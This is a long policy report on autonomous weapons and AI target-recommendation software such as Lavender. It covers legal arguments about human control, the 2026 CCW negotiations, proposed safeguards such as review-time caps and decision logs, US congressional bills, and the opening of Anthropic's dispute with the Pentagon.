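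Human soldiers set a low standard for robots to meet. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, which Arkin cites, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot also has no life to protect, an argument Heyns took seriously. He noted that a frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

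Heller develops the argument into a test. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can prove that the weapon follows the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects machines to pass in the air and at sea long before they pass in crowded cities, where they may never pass. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call this comparison unproductive and accuse him of treating human soldiers as beyond improvement. Marta Bo, another critic, points out that there are few statistics on how often soldiers make targeting errors. Heller answers that poor data and unrealistic training are problems for soldiers too, since no exercise can reproduce the fear of death.

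His test is a good one, but armed forces have published nothing that would let an outsider apply it. Arkin's case also covers only some kinds of wrongful killing. The school in Minab was on a target list because of an outdated file, not because of fear or anger, and a machine working from that file would have struck the same building. A robot would not have murdered young Colombians for extra leave, but a colonel who wanted a promotion could have ordered it to kill them, and it would have carried out the order.

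### What the law already forbids

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012. Schmitt (2013) responded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, arguing that they are not unlawful as such. The law distinguishes between weapons that are illegal in themselves and illegal uses of legal weapons. Biological weapons are illegal even against enemy troops, while a rifle is legal even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian. Schmitt argued that most autonomous weapons are like the rifle in this respect. A drone that hunts tanks may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful over a city where it can't tell a tank from a bus.

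He is probably right about the existing law, but one of his reasons for calling a ban premature no longer holds. He wrote, "No such weapons have even left the drawing board," but now they have. His approach also requires someone to judge each use, which is difficult if the drone has no communications link and leaves no record.

### Why a score doesn't settle a person's status

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an act counts if it is likely to harm one side in the war, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to support the other side. Driving ammunition to a gun at the front counts, while driving it from a factory to a port usually doesn't, though the two drivers' phone records might look the same.

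The ICRC also accepts that a force may attack members of an armed group at any time if their continuing role is to fight, but it excludes the group's recruiters and financiers. Even if Lavender had identified Hamas members perfectly, its score would not have shown whether a particular man fired rockets or kept the accounts.

A second difficulty is applying a percentage for a group to one person. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator sneaked in is therefore 50.1%. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, yet few people would think it fair to make that spectator pay, because the figure would be the same even if he had bought a ticket.

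Similarly, if 90 of the 100 men in a village are fighters, each man, including the ten farmers, has a 90% chance of being a fighter. A sniper who thinks she sees a man carrying a rocket launcher may also be wrong one time in ten, but her evidence depends on what that man is doing. Software such as Lavender falls somewhere in between. It uses facts about the individual, but many of them, such as who else is in his WhatsApp group, depend on other people.

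All evidence is uncertain, and the law asks for feasible checks rather than certainty. It sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, but an attacker who is in doubt must treat the person as a civilian. A score can be a good reason to look more closely at someone, but Human Rights Watch warns that civilians will be less protected if states accept such scores as substitutes for a legal assessment.

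The problem is smaller when the law depends on visible signs. Heller points out that soldiers wear uniforms and raise their hands to surrender, so recognising these signs may be all the law requires. He accepts that some decisions about direct participation in hostilities need a person, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. His argument is therefore strongest for wars between regular armies and weakest for wars like the one in Gaza.

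### Why proportionality resists calculation

Military advantage and civilian lives can't be measured in the same unit, and military advantage changes by the hour. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while an enemy brigade is waiting to cross it and almost none the next morning. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided. Heyns doubted that programmers could translate this standard into code.

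People don't apply it consistently either. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian deaths differently. Daniel Statman and colleagues reported in 2020 that military and academic experts gave widely different answers to the same hypothetical cases. A program trained on such answers would learn a compromise between people who disagree. Nobody would have to defend that compromise, whereas a commander who approves a strike can at least be asked for reasons.

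### Does a person's approval remove the objections?

Most of these arguments began as objections to autonomous weapons. They apply differently when software only recommends a target and a person has to approve it.

| Objection | Autonomous weapon | Software with an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | The commander chooses the area and the type of target, but not the victim | Somebody approves the victim, perhaps knowing only what the software shows |
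| Dignity | Nobody considers the particular person | Somebody does, unless the approval is nominal |
| Loss of moral restraint | Fewer people take part, but killing is easier to order | Many people take part, quickly and repeatedly |
| Status by score | Nobody can correct a mistake after launch if the link is cut | The approver can correct it with independent information |
| Proportionality | The commander must judge it in advance, for every target the weapon might find | The approver can judge it for this target, if the casualty estimate is sound |

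Only the dignity objection clearly separates the two, and only if the approver really considers the person targeted. Sparrow saw this in 2007, when he described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe and asked whether the pilot is responsible if the icon is wrong.

The worry about moral restraint may apply even more strongly to software whose targets a person approves than to autonomous weapons. One officer who worked through Lavender's list said he judged dozens of people a day, a task that an autonomous drone spares its operators. In Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz doesn't count Lavender or Gospel as autonomous weapons, but she says such systems make people part of a faster chain of action that erodes their restraint.

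Requiring approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. The officer who approved the strike on the bakery is the easiest person to accuse because he signed the form. But if he had 20 seconds and no photograph, punishing him alone would be as unfair as punishing Sparrow's commander for a choice the machine made. The people who decided that 20 seconds was enough had more control over what happened, though their names may not be on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

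## What international rules are proposed, and why is there no treaty?

Most governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons support banning the most dangerous ones and restricting how armed forces use the rest. The ICRC proposed this approach in 2021. In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, renewed their joint appeal for a binding agreement.

### Two bans, and limits on everything else

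One proposed ban would cover unpredictable weapons, which JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes as those whose operators can't predict the outcome of using force. A drone that kept learning after launch might be an example, because nobody would have tested the version of the software it attacks with. The other would cover weapons that select people as targets. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that letting an algorithm make such decisions crosses "a moral red line" and that better technology can't fix the problem.

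Other autonomous weapons, such as guns that protect ships from missiles, would stay legal within limits. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* describes these limits as regulations to ensure human control. The ICRC wants to limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of attacks, and the weapons' use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

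Area and duration matter because a weapon that searches a larger area for longer passes more objects that it could mistake for targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone's software mistakes one civilian tractor in 500 for a tank. If the drone searches a few fields for ten minutes and passes five tractors, the chance that it attacks one is about 1%. If it searches a whole district for hours and passes 1,000 tractors without finding a tank, the chance is about 86%.

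The ICRC's proposed limit on targets would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and regain protection once they get off, perhaps while a drone is still on its way. The limit would also bar autonomous attacks on a drone workshop, which is military only because of how the enemy uses it. A force could still bomb the workshop if a person selected it.

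### Three versions of the rules

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the CCW talks on these weapons to a mandate that states agreed in 2013. States met informally from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, in which their officials negotiate. From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. That wording let states draft rules without agreeing whether those rules would be legally binding.

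GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. States dispute even the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that insist on keeping it because it is in the group's mandate. Others, including Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland, want to drop it, partly because the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill.

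The table compares the group's July 2026 draft with the rules sought by the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations.

| | Expert group's draft, July 2026 | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Lethal systems that identify, select and engage targets without intervention | Weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention | All weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor data |
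| Unpredictable weapons | No use if their effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires | Ban | Ban on any weapon that people can't meaningfully control |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | Ban on development and use | Ban |
| Permitted targets | No special limit | Only objects that are military by nature | Limits that keep each attack under human control |
| Role of people | Human judgement and control, with four specific measures | Keep all four measures in full detail | Meaningful human control over every use of force |
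| Testing | In realistic and varied conditions | Keep this requirement | Predictable, reliable and explainable systems |
| Legal form | Left open | Binding protocol to the CCW | Binding treaty |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticizes the draft mainly because it doesn't ban weapons that target people and no longer limits targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions did. Even so, the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. That was probably sensible, because reopening the text would have given its opponents another chance to cut it.

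The ICRC's proposed ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It would also cover weapons programmed to recognise people. A drone that recognised infantrymen would be banned, but one that recognised tanks would stay legal, even though it would kill the crew. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people wouldn't seriously risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

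This restriction would weaken Ukraine's defence against Russian infantry advancing on foot. Some cases are also borderline. For example, soldiers sometimes attack on motorcycles, and software that recognises a moving motorcycle will usually recognise its rider too.

The expert group adopted its final report on September 4, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, called the consensus among 128 states "positive news", The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down and blames those two countries. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The report still refers to human judgement and control, but Türkiye said these references create no new legal standard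 and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the group asked what that control would consist of. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target is not meaningful control. The word "meaningful" was therefore meant from the start to rule out nominal approval.

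Roff and Moyes listed four requirements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users must have accurate information about the weapon, the place and the result they want. Someone must be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable afterwards.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract, two-part definition in 2018. Under the "tracking" condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. For example, a drone sent to attack tanks should hold fire when an ambulance is driving beside one, if its commander would. Under the "tracing" condition, it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted moral responsibility for it. This definition doesn't require anyone to watch the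 drone during the attack, so a weapon could meet it without a radio link, whereas Roff and Moyes would at least ask whether somebody could still intervene.

The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive on autonomous weapons. Its 2018 paper for the CCW argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, approving the weapon's recommendations by reflex. It also argued that automation can carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control. Russia accepts that people should control weapons, but it wants each state to choose the method and objects to such terms as political rather than legal.

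The American argument is a good argument against counting button presses, but Roff and Moyes made the same point. Judgement alone is not enough either, because a commander can think carefully before releasing a drone and then be unable to stop it when a school bus appears. The expert group tried to combine judgement with control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), delegations in September 2025 were still debating what the phrase meant. That uncertainty helps explain why the ICRC fought to keep the draft's four specific measures.

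### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start that year. Any of the 128 members could block them, because the members decide by consensus.

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, including 66 CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The 98 may include countries outside the CCW, and being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a particular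 text.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. A dispute over observers' rights held up the conference on its first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold reconstructs what then happened to the proposed mandate, partly from accounts of closed meetings.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What it conceded |
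|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A dozen states had wanted a deadline of one year |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | All the main parts were now in square brackets, which mark text that states haven't agreed |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
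| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | It might no longer be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing about whether it would be binding |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiations, prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The diplomats emerged with the last version at 4:30 a.m.

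The change of verb may matter less than it seems. The UN General Assembly set up a committee in 2019, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. But that committee's mandate was for a convention, while the mandate agreed in Geneva is only for an instrument and leaves its legal status open.

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Every state will still have a veto over the text and over any later decision to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, describing the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two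 more years." Switzerland's view has some merit, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and now it must write the instrument itself. However, the mandate doesn't specify what the instrument should contain.

### Why Russia and the United States object

Russia argues that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that Russia also cited its own 2024 paper, in which it asked the expert group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favours voluntary standards, and NPR reports that it proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. In an earlier paper for the CCW, it argued that autonomous functions can reduce civilian deaths by making weapons more accurate, and that a ban could prevent that reduction. Türkiye doesn't want the expert group's work to lead to a binding treaty and prefers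 a document that records where states agree.

As Russia says, existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban those that target people or set a minimum level of human involvement. It leaves the decision in each case to a commander, who may not know how the software behaves. A specific ban would be easier to apply, though it would sometimes forbid an attack that would have harmed no civilians. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often commanders would judge correctly without a ban, and nobody has reliable figures on that.

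A practical objection to a treaty is that states couldn't easily check each other's compliance. Someone can make a Patriot battery autonomous by changing its mode, and a software update could make a drone autonomous. Inspectors would have to examine the code, which an army could replace the next day. The CCW's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has no inspection system, yet armed forces appear to have largely respected it. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies already use some and see a large advantage in having more.

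A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. They may have expected that even a treaty they refused to sign would make their weapons harder to justify, sell or use alongside allies.

### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as others have before. After the CCW agreed only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada led separate talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. Norway led similar talks on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty banning them in 2008.

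A treaty could also go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote rather than by consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly has already passed resolutions on autonomous weapons. In the first committee vote, in 2023, 164 states supported a text that Austria had tabled with 43 other sponsors, according to the ICRC. The United States voted for that text, but in the committee vote of November 2025 it was one of five states against, along with Russia, while 156 were in favour. These votes show broad concern, but the resolutions aren't binding, and some states that support them might not sign a treaty.

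A treaty can still have some effect without the largest military powers. Russia, China and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. But members can leave when they feel threatened, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have done since 2025 because of the danger from Russia. The same fear might keep them out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The supply of these weapons would also be harder to control than that of mines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

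### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States has promoted a voluntary alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it published in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states pledge to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They also pledge to train staff to avoid automation bias and to ensure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

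The declaration prohibits no weapon, and a state that ignores it faces no legal consequences. But it covers decision-support software, which the CCW text leaves out. Human Rights Watch objects that declarations of this kind use abstract language about "responsibility" that can obscure duties states already have under international law. The objection seems fair, since a military could follow the declaration's guidance on training officers about automation bias and still give them 20 seconds to approve each target.

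### Why a treaty might not cover kill lists

Software such as Gospel or Lavender doesn't fit the expert group's definition, because a person has to act on its recommendation before an attack. A treaty based on that definition could ban a drone that selects one man on its own while allowing a program that marks 37,000 people for officers to approve.

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examined whether autonomous weapons and decision-support systems need the same rules. People who use an autonomous weapon make their legal judgements before they activate it, so the rules have to ensure that those judgements remain valid until the attack ends. For decision-support systems, the rules have to address how far a person may rely on the output while making the judgement. They warn that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if operators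 passively approve whatever it recommends.

The existing duty to review new weapons has a similar gap. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named, requires states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty clearly covers an autonomous drone, but whether it covers a program that only suggests targets is less clear. The ICRC argues that software should count as a method of warfare if it influences how a force uses its weapons.

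Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments. One is to add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise. But those talks potentially put landmines and AI-guided drones in the same category, so they may miss problems specific to AI, such as where its data come from. Decision-support software also does far more than targeting, so diplomats would have to either pick out a small part of it or discuss everything superficially.

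A separate process could cover subjects such as surveillance and human rights. But it would take years to set up and might produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons, which would be a problem for a system like the Patriot that can switch between the two categories. The third option, general rules on military AI that don't mention decision-support systems, is the most flexible, but the rules would probably be too vague to prevent particular harms. Blanchard and Bruun, writing in 2025, think the evidence could justify any of the three. The outcome in Geneva has since made the first option less attractive, because Russia or the United States could veto rules on targeting software as easily as rules on drones.

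In June 2026 governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for separate, informal exchanges on military AI, which the General Assembly had requested in resolution 80/58. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states agree on safeguards, including limits that keep the speed and number of decisions within what people can handle. Both groups also want armed forces to disclose how they use AI in attacks.

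This proposal's weak point is the word "basis". Israel already says that neither Habsora nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, and other armed forces could make the same claim. A moratorium on every use of AI that contributes to a strike would stop an analyst from using software to find a hidden rocket launcher in a photograph and then checking the result. It would also fail to restrict schemes that reward kills, because they can work without AI.

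Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments look at how people and machines divide the work in practice, rather than at the type of system. A treaty could then treat software as an autonomous weapon whenever the person approving its targets lacks the time or information to reject them. Under such a rule, if officers approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds each, Lavender would count as an autonomous weapon that targets people, and the ICRC's proposed ban would apply to it.

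## What limits can armed forces, legislatures and AI suppliers set?

An army can give the officers who approve strikes more time and better information without waiting for a treaty. It can also limit how old a target file may be and how many strikes one officer may approve in a day. A legislature can make such limits compulsory, and a company can refuse to sell its software to armies that don't adopt them.

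The table lists nine safeguards and the decisions each one covers. The costs are rough estimates, since armed forces have published almost no measurements.

| Safeguard | Decisions it covers | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in the conditions of use | Any that the software takes part in | Weeks or months before first use, none per strike |
| Expiry dates on target data | Naming, releasing force | Minutes with a recent photograph, hours if a drone must take one |
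| Second independent source | Naming | Hours or days |
| Protected-site check | Naming, assigning a weapon, releasing force | Seconds for software, minutes for a person |
| Cap on approvals per reviewer | Naming, releasing force | Fewer strikes, unless the force adds reviewers |
| Named approver | Any decision with a name attached | Almost none |
| Decision logs | All four | Almost none if the software keeps them |
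| Outside audit | All four, afterwards | None per strike |
| Published civilian-harm data | The combined result of all four | None per strike |

### Checks before a file reaches the approver

Testing should catch software that works in one place and fails in another, but small tests reveal little about rare mistakes. If a program makes no false identifications in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would misidentify 100 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles it examined in a city. Testing also becomes a formality if the force updates the software or moves it to another country but still relies on the old certificate.

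ARI wants suppliers to pass certification before the Pentagon awards them a contract. Each would have to provide a "model card", a standard document listing the software's training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI argues that by the time troops receive a system, its design has largely determined how well people can oversee it.

Expiry dates on target files help a force catch targets that have changed since someone last looked, such as the school in Minab. They needn't be expensive. If a force keeps 10,000 files, requires a new photograph for each every 90 days and takes half an hour to check each one, the work comes to 5,000 hours every 90 days, or about ten full-time analysts. The expiry period must run from the date of the photograph, because if it runs from the last review, an analyst can renew a file by opening it and clicking "confirm". Some facts also go out of date faster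 than others, since a man may lend out his phone tomorrow but a bridge stays where it is.

A second source catches mistakes in the first only if the two have different origins. A force can also relax the rule requiring a second source in an afternoon, as Israel reportedly did at the start of the war in Gaza. Anyone who relaxes the rule should have to sign an order with an end date.

A protected-site check compares the target with the no-strike list, so it can stop an attack on a clinic if the clinic is on the list. In November 2015, General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described how this comparison failed before the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The aircraft had taken off early without the no-strike information. A minute before firing, its crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had the list but didn't notice the match, although software could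 have compared the two in less than a second.

The check loses its value if the software gives too many warnings. In a dense city, almost every building is within a few hundred metres of a school or mosque, so officers would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them. A better design would block the strike when the target itself is on the list and warn about a neighbouring site only when the chosen weapon could damage it.

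### Limits on the approver's workload

A cap on approvals prevents a commander from coping with a shortage of time by shortening each review. If every review must take at least ten minutes, an officer can finish 48 in an eight-hour shift. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. At ten minutes per target, eight officers could have reviewed that many, and 21 could have reviewed the thousand or so targets struck on the first day. More officers would be needed in practice, because they would also review targets they rejected, but a force with thousands of intelligence staff could supply them.

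ARI wants Congress to set a much lower minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might let a ship's officer notice that a supposed missile is climbing like an airliner. It would do little to help someone approving names or buildings as targets, who could still approve 720 an hour. The reviews described by B., the Israeli officer, lasted 20 seconds, four times as long as ARI's minimum.

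An officer can get around either minimum by leaving a file open and looking at something else, so the force should plant known errors in files to see whether reviewers use the time. Commanders can also put ten buildings in one file and count it as one approval. To prevent this, the cap should count people and buildings rather than signatures.

Naming the approver addresses a different failure, in which everyone who handled a target can say somebody else decided. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. But it defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be a general responsible for thousands of strikes who has seen none of the files. Investigators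 would have someone to blame, but they wouldn't know who looked at the bakery. They would also need the names of whoever set the software's cut-off, scored the target and chose the bomb.

### What investigators need afterwards

Schiff's bill would also require records of the target data, the software's decision logic and its operators' actions, in enough detail for later review. Such records would have shown whether Central Command used AI in its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

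A useful log would include the software version, the score and cut-off, the age of each source, and which documents the approver opened and for how long. A timestamped approval alone shows only that somebody clicked. The log would also keep the targets that people refused, because without them a force can't measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. A language model's explanation of its own ranking isn't a reliable record of its "decision logic".

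Outside auditors can find mistakes that everyone inside the force has come to accept, such as a definition of "operative" that includes rescue workers. They need security clearance and must choose the files themselves, at random, because the force would show them only its best work.

Armed forces can also learn from near misses. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An officer who nearly approved a strike on a clinic has no similar incentive to report it. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a Pentagon programme for reporting and correcting AI incidents, but an internal programme cannot replace an audit.

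Published casualty figures can reveal failures that earlier checks missed. Since 2018, US law has required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. The figures mean little if the armed force counts only deaths it can confirm from the air. The force should publish the date and place of each strike so that relatives and groups such as Airwars can compare the official account with their own evidence.

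### Safeguards for points and bonuses

A points scheme mainly affects ranking, and officials award the points after the strike, so they can take days to check a video without slowing anyone down.

Refusing points for an unlawful killing isn't enough to deter it if reviewers miss most cases. Suppose they detect one in 20, and each undetected killing earns 12 points as if it were lawful. The 19 undetected killings would earn 228 points, so the penalty for the detected one would have to be larger than that. The penalty also can't replace a criminal investigation, because a unit with enough points could then commit a war crime and lose only points.

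Large fines on a whole unit also give everyone in it a reason to hide the evidence. If a soldier reports a comrade, the unit might lose its next delivery of drones. The government could reduce that pressure by waiving the fine for units that report a killing themselves and prosecuting the individuals responsible.

The reviewers who verify kills should work outside the units' chain of command, as Brave1's specialists do in Ukraine, and nobody should judge them by how many kills they confirm. They also need the complete recording, because a unit that submits its own clips can leave out the seconds in which a man raised his hands. Random checks of original footage would make such omissions riskier for the unit, though when a drone explodes on impact, the only surviving footage may be what it transmitted by radio.

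A government could also reward restraint, for example by awarding the usual 12 points when a crew breaks off an attack because its target is surrendering. Some crews would probably stage surrenders, but that would do less damage than falsely claiming kills. The points system should never award more for killing someone than for wounding them.

If Colombia's experience is a guide, though, the risk of exposure protects people at least as well as any adjustment to the prices.

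### What Congress is considering

The US Congress sets rules for the Pentagon in an annual defence act. The act for the 2026 fiscal year includes a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons and a framework for assessing AI models, according to LawAI. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the act also requires intelligence agencies to track whether their AI is effective, lawful and accountable. It warns that software may mistake people for threats because it misreads languages other than English.

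The proposals for 2027 go further. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The list of systems, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, includes "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". In practice, the list covers all four delegable decisions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". But the committee would let the Pentagon decide how much testing and human involvement to require.

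According to Arms Control Today, a Senate Armed Services Committee draft finished on June 10 would write more of the requirements into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind each target. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. None of these measures sets a minimum review time or requires a second source. The office that would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

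Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" to Mark Kelly, a U.S. senator and former Navy combat pilot. His own Senate bill was the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Two other senators proposed stricter rules.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, expressly covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations. One of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to confirm in writing that the military had tested the software realistically and could log its use. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice of each new category of software, rather than of each strike. This would cause little delay, but it would not stop an officer from later reviewing targets in 20 seconds.

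Schiff's bill contains the clearest rule on jamming. If an uncrewed weapon loses its link, it may not select a target that an authorised person hasn't already selected. That would prohibit a drone from choosing new targets after it loses contact, the use armed forces most want autonomy for. The bill's weakness is that it might not cover a program such as Maven, because it regulates weapon systems that use AI to recommend or attack targets, and Maven fires nothing itself.

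Supporters of oversight also see a risk in writing technical rules into law. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improved. A law could meet that objection by setting a required result, such as a maximum rate of missed errors, and letting the Pentagon change how it achieves that result.

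The bill has moved slowly. On July 14 a Senate motion to begin debating its version failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against when it needed 60 to pass, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

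On September 16, Congress held a hearing on AI in targeting. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

The newest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated December 8, 2026. Its joint explanatory statement suggests that negotiators from both chambers agreed on the text. They may have changed or dropped the committees' wording on AI, and the bill does not bind the Pentagon until it becomes law.

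No other country seems to have a statute written specifically for software that recommends military targets. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, also from 2024, excludes national defence. Belgium's parliament called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, but in a resolution rather than a law.

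### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded several AI companies, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that future AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted two exceptions, with assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

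Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the first exception on February 26 by saying that current models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons, though he didn't rule out that they might be one day. He justified the second by saying that AI can combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hasn't caught up with this.

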